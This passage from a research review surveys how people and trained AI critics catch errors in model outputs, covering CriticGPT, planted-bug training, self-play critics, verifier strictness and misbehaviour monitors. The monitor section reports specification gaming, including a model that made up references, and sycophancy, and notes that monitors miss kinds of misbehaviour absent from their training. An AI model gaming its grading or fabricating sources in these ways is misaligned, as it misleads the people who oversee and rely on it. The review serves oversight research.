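Goulas et al. attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, including when the grade was too low. Teachers also gave these ratings only after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice.

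A grade that is too low is like a false alarm from an AI critic, and one that is too high is like a missed error. If the result carries over, raters who review the critic's verdicts may be slower to reject unjustified criticisms from an AI than from a colleague.

People don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. The second mistake could make a checker overconfident, even one who doesn't trust the AI much. If a rater and a model both find a step convincing for the same bad reason, their agreement is weak evidence that the step is right.

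### Contradictions and prompts to look closer

In 72 conversations in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people chose the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined contradictions within a single answer. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional AI. Half the answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation. When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, but also with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

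Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

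Kim and colleagues did not randomly assign the contradictions, which arose when ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The three questions may therefore have differed in other ways, such as how plausible the wrong answer seemed. No correct answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment also didn't test whether contradictions make people reject correct answers. Even when the explanation contained a contradiction, people accepted the wrong answer seven times out of ten.

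Raters could practise looking for contradictions, which requires less knowledge of the subject than working out the answer. But Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not help with a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other, or one that is good at deceiving people. It wouldn't help with the cosine solution either, because nothing else in that solution contradicts the false identity.

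Another approach is to make people examine the AI's reasoning before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second group had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

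People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a step failing missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that did no exercise. According to the paper's abstract, looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but the results don't show that it works better than doing no exercise.

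Another analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, suggests the opposite. In it, those who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with those who did no exercise. This analysis also reversed which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in it. Participants thought imagining a step failing was the more helpful exercise, although the group that did it missed the most errors.

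### Could practice on planted errors make raters overconfident?

None of these experiments trained people on planted errors, so they offer only indirect evidence about how such practice affects confidence. The practice could plausibly make people overconfident. Trainers may choose errors that learners can find, because learners gain little from exercises that are too hard for them. A rater who catches 18 of 20 planted errors may then assume that they also catch 90% of errors in real work.

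Suppose a rater believes they catch 90% of natural errors but actually catches 40%, and never flags a sound solution. If the model is right 75% of the time, the rater will be about 97% sure of each solution in which they find no error, when they should be 83% sure. Training may have raised their catch rate to 40%, but they could still let more errors through than before if they now ask for fewer second opinions.

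Confidence can rise faster than accuracy. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. People accepted 9 of its 13 wrong first answers, and were about as sure of these (6.2 out of 7) as of the correct answers they accepted (6.0). They then tried the same questions again with suggestions for how to challenge ChatGPT or ask it for more information. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed only 3 answers. As with the freelancers' research, the extra checking mostly made people surer of what they already believed.

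A tutorial can also distort some people's view of their own ability, even if it improves calibration on average. *Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial meant to correct people's overestimates of their competence, and it reduced those overestimates. But some people who had underestimated themselves began overestimating their performance or distrusting the AI, and relied on it less appropriately as a result.

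Research is mixed on whether AI users in general are overconfident. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that heavy or unreflective AI use is associated with poorer calibration, and that relying on outside systems can make people think they know more than they do. By contrast, the 704 people in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tended to underestimate their performance. On a final six-question test, those who had used an AI assistant scored about half a point higher than they had predicted, and those who had not used AI scored about 0.9 points higher. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

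Practice on errors could also improve calibration. Students who corrected wrong decimal solutions became better at judging their own answers, although this may be partly because they knew more about decimals. Hard exercises might even make people underconfident. The Dutch students who looked for errors in reasoning problems earned fewer than half of the available points during practice, so they had little reason to feel confident.

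The difficulty of the planted errors therefore probably matters a great deal. Trainers could include subtle natural errors and sound solutions, ask raters how sure they are of each verdict, and then show them results such as "you were 90% sure of 20 verdicts, and 13 were right". This would at least give raters a realistic estimate of their accuracy, but they may not use it well. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback meant to help people monitor their own thinking had no significant effect on how well they predicted their scores, or on how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

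## Training AI critics on errors that people insert

A rater who would never find an error alone may still recognise it once someone points it out. OpenAI tried to use this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an AI's answer, usually code, and comments on the answer's errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it, mostly on bugs that paid contractors had planted in code. This was the first experiment in training language-model critics on errors that people insert.

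OpenAI wanted to help raters because their judgements shape ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook a bug, the training rewards answers that contain it. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), mistakes get harder to notice as ChatGPT improves, because those that remain are more subtle.

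Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier used planted errors to test a critic. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead them.

### From a planted bug to a trained critic

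The training of CriticGPT went as follows:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits a subtle bug into it.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
3. The contractor gets three critiques of the code from an existing AI critic and checks that at least one of them misses the bug.
4. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description. They rate whether each one caught the bug, missed other serious problems, contained nitpicks or described problems that don't exist. They also rate its overall quality.
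5. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
6. OpenAI trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the check with three critiques, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. They also updated the critic twice, so contractors had to get some bugs past ChatGPT and others past an early CriticGPT.

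In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's location started with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out this security hole and suggested a safer comparison.

### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to judge

Suppose one critique of a program is that it fails on an empty list, and another is that it mishandles dates before 1970. A contractor who inserted the empty-list bug knows that the first critique is correct. Someone looking at unaltered code would have to investigate both, and still wouldn't know whether both critiques had missed a worse bug. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little.

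Contractors agreed more when they had a known bug to refer to. They agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug than when it was low-rated real code with no description of what was wrong.

When McAleese and colleagues left the planted-bug data out of training, the resulting critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, as scored by GPT-4 rather than human raters. The researchers suspect that the reward model was worse because contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code inconsistently. If so, planted bugs helped mainly by making the human judgements more reliable. But critics trained without them also saw fewer serious bugs, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Training on natural bugs with equally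 clear descriptions would help to separate them.

### Results on planted and natural bugs

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

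ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, without being trained as a critic. CriticGPT's lead over people is therefore weak evidence that training on planted bugs helps. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, such as how a particular Python library works. The reviewers in the *BMJ* trial may have missed planted errors for similar reasons.

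Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT, McAleese and colleagues estimate that without CriticGPT's training, a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few planted bugs. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They call the estimate naive because it extends a trend well beyond the models they trained. It also applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

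OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to both human and ChatGPT critiques in 63% of cases each (50% would mean no preference). OpenAI attributes part of the advantage over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than these natural ones and more severe on average, partly because a person had already caught every natural bug in the test. CriticGPT therefore had to apply what it had learned to bugs that were different but generally easier.

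What CriticGPT learned from planted bugs transferred unevenly to natural ones. It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search procedure that McAleese and colleagues added later, its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than those of ChatGPT, which had received much more training. But compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more natural bugs, and a larger share of its comments were right.

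The critics did not help with very hard problems. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from two attempts at a programming-contest problem, without running any code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find wrong solutions that could fool people, but they generated only one critique for each solution. Generating more critiques might have helped.

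### Answers that a first rater called flawless

A harder test of transfer uses errors that people have missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a reviewer reread the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second raters without critiques gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

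CriticGPT found errors that raters had overlooked, even outside the subject it was trained on. But the 24% covers only the answers that the critic had flagged, so it is not the share of all "flawless" answers with a serious problem. If the critic flagged 300 of 1,000 answers, reviewers with critiques would downgrade 72 of them. Second raters who checked all 1,000 without critiques would downgrade 60. In this example, the critic's main benefit would be leaving people 700 fewer answers to review.

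The critiques may also have led some reviewers to see problems that weren't there. To rule this out, researchers need answers whose errors experts have already identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides such answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts did better than the best models of the time on some of these tasks.

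### Invented bugs and nitpicks

Critics also report bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and it wrote more nitpicks than people did. In the "/safedir" example, it also listed as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, although nobody had asked for a function that could change them.

Critiques with more comments are more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. It makes the critic begin a comment by quoting part of the code, samples several continuations and keeps the best ones, then repeats the process. From 28 candidate critiques, it picks the one with the highest total:

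total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose that critique A is short and accurate, while critique B covers more but includes some doubtful claims:

| | Reward model's score | Quoted passages | Total with a bonus of 0.1 | Total with a bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 2.0 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Critique B | 1.4 | 5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The small bonus selects A and the large one selects B, so OpenAI can make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF. Finding out would have required training a separate model with each setting, which was too expensive.

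The training reward can also push a critic too far towards finding fault. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on short Python functions, half of them correct and half altered in one place. In one altered function, a formula for the nth term of a sequence used n − 2 instead of n − 1. The model earned a reward b whenever it called a function correct. If it called the function buggy, it also had to give an input that would make the function fail, and it earned a reward r if the function did fail on that input and nothing otherwise.

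If a share p of the model's inputs work, calling an altered function buggy earns pr on average, compared with b for calling it correct. When pr was too far below b, models learned to call buggy functions correct. When pr was twice b, the two code models still recognised correct functions about as well as before training, but when pr was three times b, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them. They got no reward for calling a correct function buggy, but they had learned to call altered functions buggy and did the same with correct ones, which look much the same.

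A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score mathematical proofs as experts had scored them. The model could earn the full reward for giving a flawed proof a low score, even if the flaw it described didn't exist. CriticGPT's training reduced this problem because contractors could check each critique against the bug they had inserted.

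Shao and colleagues had no planted errors to check against, so they trained a second model to judge whether the flaws reported by the first model were real and justified its score. They then made the first model's reward depend on this judgement too. The average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its scores remained as accurate. But the second model also supplied these quality ratings, so the first model may partly have learned to write critiques that the second one rates highly.

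### What contractors added to the critic's work

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write reviews that started from CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept or deleted comments, but less often reworded them or added their own. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's, and more complete than reviews by contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by contractors working alone. Contractors therefore mostly removed bad comments and seldom found bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

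On natural bugs, raters preferred these joint reviews to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone. The difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI also reports that invented bugs sometimes led raters to make mistakes.

A weaker critic may not improve human reviews. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review some of them. When developers started from a review by ChatGPT, they found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as when they worked alone. ChatGPT's own reviews identified 42% on average. The developers kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned and found hardly any planted problems that it had missed. They saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

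Most of the problems planted in this experiment made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated lines, so the results may not hold for subtle bugs. Still, in both experiments, people and AI together found roughly as much as the better of the two did alone. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own. That would also keep reviewers in the habit of searching.

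Neither experiment tested whether people became better at reviewing code without help. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT had an unusual amount of practice at something close to the deliberate erring in Wong's experiments, where students wrote plausible mistakes and then corrected them. OpenAI could have given the contractors unfamiliar code to review before and after the months they spent planting bugs, but McAleese and colleagues report no such test.

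### Planted or natural errors for training

Critics trained on planted errors can do well on similar errors but badly on real ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that many earlier bug detectors, trained on artificial bugs, reached over 90% accuracy in tests, but fewer than 10% of their warnings were right when they scanned real software. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between artificial and real bugs.

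As with the two raters in the earlier example, the rarity of real bugs could by itself produce much of such a drop. If 1% of functions are buggy and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest, only about 8% of its warnings are correct. The paper's remedy, training detectors first on artificial bugs and then on real ones, worked well on real software.

Training on inserted errors may not prepare a model to catch natural ones, even when the two look the same. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) used a program to insert errors into worked solutions of four-digit multiplications, then trained small models to notice and correct them. For 99% of the natural errors tested from the Gemma 3 model, an identical error appeared among 10,000 that the program generated for the same step. Even so, the trained Gemma 3 recognised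 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. The gap was smaller for another model, Qwen2.5, which recognised 100% of inserted errors and 78% of natural ones.

Wu and colleagues think the difference lies in where the errors occur. The program put errors in random places, while a model makes them in calculations it tends to get wrong. A model that gets a sum wrong may also accept the wrong answer when checking its work. Critics that review a different model's work might be less prone to this.

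Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also compared the two kinds of training, using table reading as the task, in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*. They trained one small critic on natural errors, such as copying a value from the wrong column, and another on errors that a program had inserted. They scored both with F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. The critic trained on natural errors averaged 78%, compared with 70% for the same model without training. The critic trained on inserted errors improved on familiar material but got worse on financial tables and on answers from a different type of model.

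This comparison somewhat favours natural errors, because the same AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled both the natural errors used for training and the answers used for testing. The critic trained on natural errors may have learned some of that model's labelling patterns as well as how to find errors.

How an error arises may also matter. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told AI agents either to insert a bug into existing software or to add a new feature, which sometimes broke something by accident. The accidental bugs involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones. Models learned more from the accidental bugs, but they were learning to fix bugs rather than find them in a review.

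In most of these experiments, programs or AI agents inserted the errors. CriticGPT's contractors worked harder to make their bugs subtle, and training on those bugs helped it catch natural ones. But the gaps in what it learned suggest that a critic trained on inserted errors also needs some natural ones. McAleese and colleagues also proposed training models to insert bugs, since those bugs might be closer to the mistakes that models usually make.

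### Code review since CriticGPT

OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but was not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer, while bugs in real software often depend on code elsewhere in the project. Their newer reviewer can search the whole project and run code. They credit these abilities and dedicated training for its better results, and do not mention planted bugs.

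They also chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They describe the value of a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right about a bug that would waste an hour, or a 75% chance for a bug that would waste only 10 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a more sensitive checker for training models, where false alarms don't take up a developer's time. This partly answers McAleese and colleagues' open question about the best setting. At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 53% of the newer reviewer's comments.

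General-purpose models have since become much better at finding natural bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers did not know that the changes contained bugs. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 72% of cases, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It caught 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before accepting the change, but only 64% of those found afterwards. AI reviewers also did much worse on one company's private software, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The test counts only known bugs, so it doesn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

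## Training AI critics on errors that models write

To train CriticGPT, people inserted each bug by hand. A model can write wrong steps much more cheaply, but the training method then has to deal with some altered steps that are still right and others that are too obviously wrong to teach a critic anything.

### A game between two models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, did this with a game between two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the generator, rewrites a correct step as a wrong one. The other, the Self-Play Critic, judges whether a step is right. Chen and colleagues first taught both copies the basics with PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions whose steps people had labelled as right or wrong. The game then runs as follows:

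1. A third model, the solver, writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and the program picks one of its steps at random.
2. The generator chooses one of five kinds of error (faulty logic, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach) and rewrites the step.
3. The solver completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.
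4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, writes a short analysis and concludes that the step is correct or incorrect.
5. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed.

Training then makes both models more likely to repeat what earned them a high reward. The critic also judges correct steps, so it can't do well by rejecting every step.

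In the cosine problem, for example, a correct solution might use cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to get from cos 208° to cos 152°. The generator could change 360° to 180°, which gives cos(−28°). Suppose the solver reaches the right answer, 152, in 14 of 16 attempts from the original step and in none of 16 from the altered one. The altered step then counts as an error, and if the critic accepts it, the critic gets −1 and the generator +1. If the solver had reached 152 even once from the altered step, the generator would have received −1 and the step would not have gone to the critic.

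Most rewrites failed to stop the solver. Of every 1,000 steps that the first version of the generator altered, about 215 stopped the solver, and about 44 of those also got past the first version of the critic. Of every 1,000 that the final version altered, about 336 stopped the solver, and about 102 of those also got past the same critic.

### Why a closer match helped

After one round of training, the new critic missed only 13.2% of the new generator's errors. When Chen and colleagues trained the critic further on games between these two, its accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. When they instead trained it on games between the new generator and the original critic, which missed 32.5% of the generator's errors, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

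A likely reason is that the critic learns most from the errors it misses. In 1,000 games, the uneven match produces 132 missed errors and the closer one 325. Chen and colleagues filled half of the critic's training data with wrong judgements, so the uneven match gave them fewer different mistakes to use. They suspect that the critic in the uneven match overfitted, or learned the particular examples too closely. They compared only these two matches, so the best miss rate for training remains unknown.

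Having the critic judge the same altered step four times also helped. When some judgements were right and others wrong, training could contrast them directly. After the first round, the critic reached 76.8% with these contrasts and 75.0% without them.

### Tests with human-labelled errors

Researchers test critics of mathematical reasoning on natural errors that people have labelled. Four such tests matter here:

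| Test | Solutions | What people labelled |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Written by GPT models | Each step |
| ProcessBench | Written by 12 models, for problems from school to Olympiad level | The first wrong step |
| DeltaBench | Long reasoning by models such as DeepSeek's R1 | The wrong steps |
| Hard2Verify | For problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad | The first wrong step |

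PRM800K alone needed 800,000 human labels to cover just 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, point out.

Chen and colleagues used the first three tests in an easier form. They cut each solution off after a certain step and asked the critic whether the last step was right, so it didn't have to search for the error. Half of the steps were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% before the game to 77.7% after two rounds, and on PRM800K from 71.0% to 75.8%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 70.1% and 68.5%.

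The hit rates and false-alarm rates show where the gains came from:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% | 1.11 |
| PRM800K, after the game | 76.9% | 25.2% | 1.40 |
| DeltaBench, before the game | 64.0% | 54.1% | 0.26 |
| DeltaBench, after the game | 52.8% | 31.8% | 0.54 |

On PRM800K, most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, the critic caught fewer errors after the game, but its false alarms fell even more, so d′ still rose. Someone who used it to monitor long reasoning without adjusting its threshold would miss 47% of the errors, up from 36% before the game.

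Chen and colleagues say the method removes the need for people to label individual steps. The game doesn't need these labels, but both models learned from PRM800K before the game started, and its problems came from the same dataset. ProcessBench and DeltaBench are therefore better tests of whether the critic's skill carries over to new material.

The critic also helped models while they solved problems. When Qwen2.5-32B had to rewrite each step that the critic rejected, up to five times, its accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 78% to 83%.

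### Errors that the filter discards

The game's filter classifies a step by the answer the solver reaches after it. It discards a false step if the solver still reaches the right answer, so the game gives the critic no practice on flawed reasoning that ends correctly. It would also count a true but unhelpful step as an error if the step led the solver to a wrong answer every time.

The number of attempts also matters, because with only a few, some harmless steps will be mistaken for serious errors. A solver that would succeed from an altered step 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing four times in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Chen and colleagues also removed problems that the solver had failed in all four preliminary attempts, so the critic never practised on problems too hard for the solver.

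Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical deductions that a theorem prover has verified. Their program changes one step according to a template, confirms that the new step is invalid, and recalculates all the later steps as if the false conclusion were true. They also put the whole chain into ordinary language. Nothing after the error contradicts it, so a critic has to notice that the step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

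They used these chains to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not only its final answer. To see whether the skill carried over from logic to mathematics, they tested one of these models on ProcessBench in its usual form, where the checker has to find the first error. The score combines two shares:

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A checker that accepts everything scores 0, because a is 0. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.1 out of 100 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. So the training taught it something that applies outside logic, but not much. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, scored 65.9 with no special training. Chi and Wang note that their templates may not cover the range of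 errors that models make in ordinary reasoning.

### Planted errors in medical reasoning

Most of this research uses mathematics, where a solver or theorem prover can test a step. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for a system that predicts a patient's risk of an illness or death and explains the prediction with quotations from the patient's records. They had GPT-4o-mini alter three to seven steps in each explanation. An altered step might invent a fact, change a number or date, replace a specific claim with a vague one, misstate how much a finding affected the prediction, or cite the wrong document.

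Li and colleagues reworded some of the unaltered steps because the altered ones might otherwise have been easy to recognise from GPT-4o-mini's style alone. They also deleted steps from some explanations so that the verifier would learn to detect missing content.

The verifier would rate a randomly chosen step with a planted error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered step about 98% of the time. Its results on natural errors were much weaker. Llama-3.1-70B wrote ten explanations for each of 300 patients, the verifier ranked them, and an AI judge checked whether each explanation's reasoning followed from the quoted evidence. Only 42.3% of the lowest-ranked explanations passed, compared with 54.1% of the others. Of the top-ranked explanations, 56.7% passed, barely more than the 53% average for all ten.

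The training labels may explain part of this gap. Li and colleagues treated the system's unaltered explanations as correct, but on one dataset only 53% to 65% of its explanations, depending on the language model, passed all of the team's checks. The verifier may therefore have learned to accept some natural errors. No experts labelled the errors in the 3,000 test explanations, so the verifier's hit rate on natural errors is unknown.

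### Training on a model's own mistakes

Wu and colleagues found an even wider gap in small Sudoku puzzles than in multiplication. A model trained on inserted errors recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. Developers can avoid this problem by training critics on natural errors, but someone has to mark those errors first.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a model to check its own solutions. The model attempts a problem and then reviews its attempt against a reference solution, which makes errors easier to find. They then train the model to write a similar review without the reference, and also reward it for correctly judging whether the attempt was right.

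Wu and Raghunathan tested the method by having Qwen3-8B revise its solutions in response to the reviews, for up to 20 rounds. On science questions that the model had never solved in preliminary attempts, it reached the right answer 21.0% of the time with the trained verifier and 2.1% with an untrained one. On hard mathematics problems, the figures were 27.4% and 20.6%.

These results show that the reviews helped the model solve problems, but they don't measure the verifier's hit rate or false-alarm rate. In a further test, Wu and Raghunathan supplied the correct verdicts themselves, and feedback from the trained verifier still raised success on hard mathematics problems by 3.2 percentage points more than feedback from the untrained one. Training had therefore improved the verifier's explanations of errors as well as its verdicts. They repeated the whole procedure for science, including the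 training, so the results don't show that a verifier trained on mathematics can check science.

Showing a verifier the right final answer can also mislead it. Rahman and colleagues found that a verifier with the answer tends to accept flawed steps when a solution reaches that answer and to reject sound steps when it doesn't. They had a model check each solution 16 times without the answer, and labelled each step by majority vote. A critic trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels made using the answer and 63.9 for one trained on labels from a single check. The voted labels agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting scored only slightly higher than using the answer, but the result suggests that developers can manage without an answer key. Voting doesn't catch errors that the model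 misses in most of its checks.

### From easy cases to subtler ones

Monitors may also have to catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples that were fairly easy to construct. The examples included insecure code, harmful answers, and sycophancy, which here means bending an answer towards a hint or the user's opinion. The researchers then tested the monitor on specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task or in how it is graded. In one case, a model exploited the lack of any check on its references by making them up.

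The monitor did well on the types of misbehaviour it was trained on. On insecure code, for example, its miss rate fell from 59% to 0% and its false-alarm rate from 29% to 2%. But on specification gaming in programming tasks, its miss rate rose from 49% to 70%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains are mostly limited to the kinds of misbehaviour in the training data.

Their false-alarm rates suggest a more favourable reading. The table gives results for specification gaming in programming tasks, with d′ calculated from the two rates:

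| Monitor's training | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 35% | 0.41 |
| Insecure code only | 86% | 6% | 0.47 |
| Sycophantic answers to questions only | 7% | 89% | 0.25 |
| All the training data | 70% | 7% | 0.95 |

Training on all the data made the monitor somewhat better at telling gaming from honest work, but also much less ready to flag anything. Lowering its threshold might recover many of the missed cases. The two narrower kinds of training mainly moved the threshold, in opposite directions. The monitor trained on all the data was the best of these, but it was still far from reliable. The average of its hit rate and the share of honest work it passed was only about 62%, up from 58% without training.

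### Verifier strictness

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "strictness" to mean a verifier's response bias. A lenient verifier may accept a wrong step even though it can detect the mistake. In that case, changing its threshold may help more than training it on more errors.

A critic's strictness can vary with the material. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one process reward model caught 73% of the errors in PRM800K, with a false-alarm rate of 26%. On the longer reasoning in DeltaBench, it caught only 27%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. On DeltaBench, its average accuracy was slightly lower than the Self-Play Critic's (58.5% against 60.5%), but its d′ was higher (about 0.67 against 0.54). So the Self-Play Critic's lead in accuracy may come from a better-placed threshold.

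Training often works partly by correcting how strict a critic is. *OSReward* (2026) describes a model trained to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. The original model was almost completely lenient, and the first stage of training helped mainly by correcting this.

Zhou and colleagues changed strictness without any training, by changing numbers inside the model while it checked a solution:

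1. They had the verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions for which it found the error at least once and accepted everything at least once.
2. They recorded the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text so far, at the paragraph break just before the verifier discussed the wrong step.
3. They averaged the hidden states that came before correct rejections and subtracted the average of those that came before mistaken acceptances. The result is a direction that points towards greater strictness.
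4. When the verifier checked new solutions, they added a multiple of this direction to its hidden state at every paragraph break.

They used sound solutions in the same way to find a direction towards leniency. On competition problems from ProcessBench, steering Qwen3-8B towards strictness made it accept 33.3% fewer flawed solutions, and steering it towards leniency made it reject 56.5% fewer sound ones. These are the best results from dozens of combinations of settings, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

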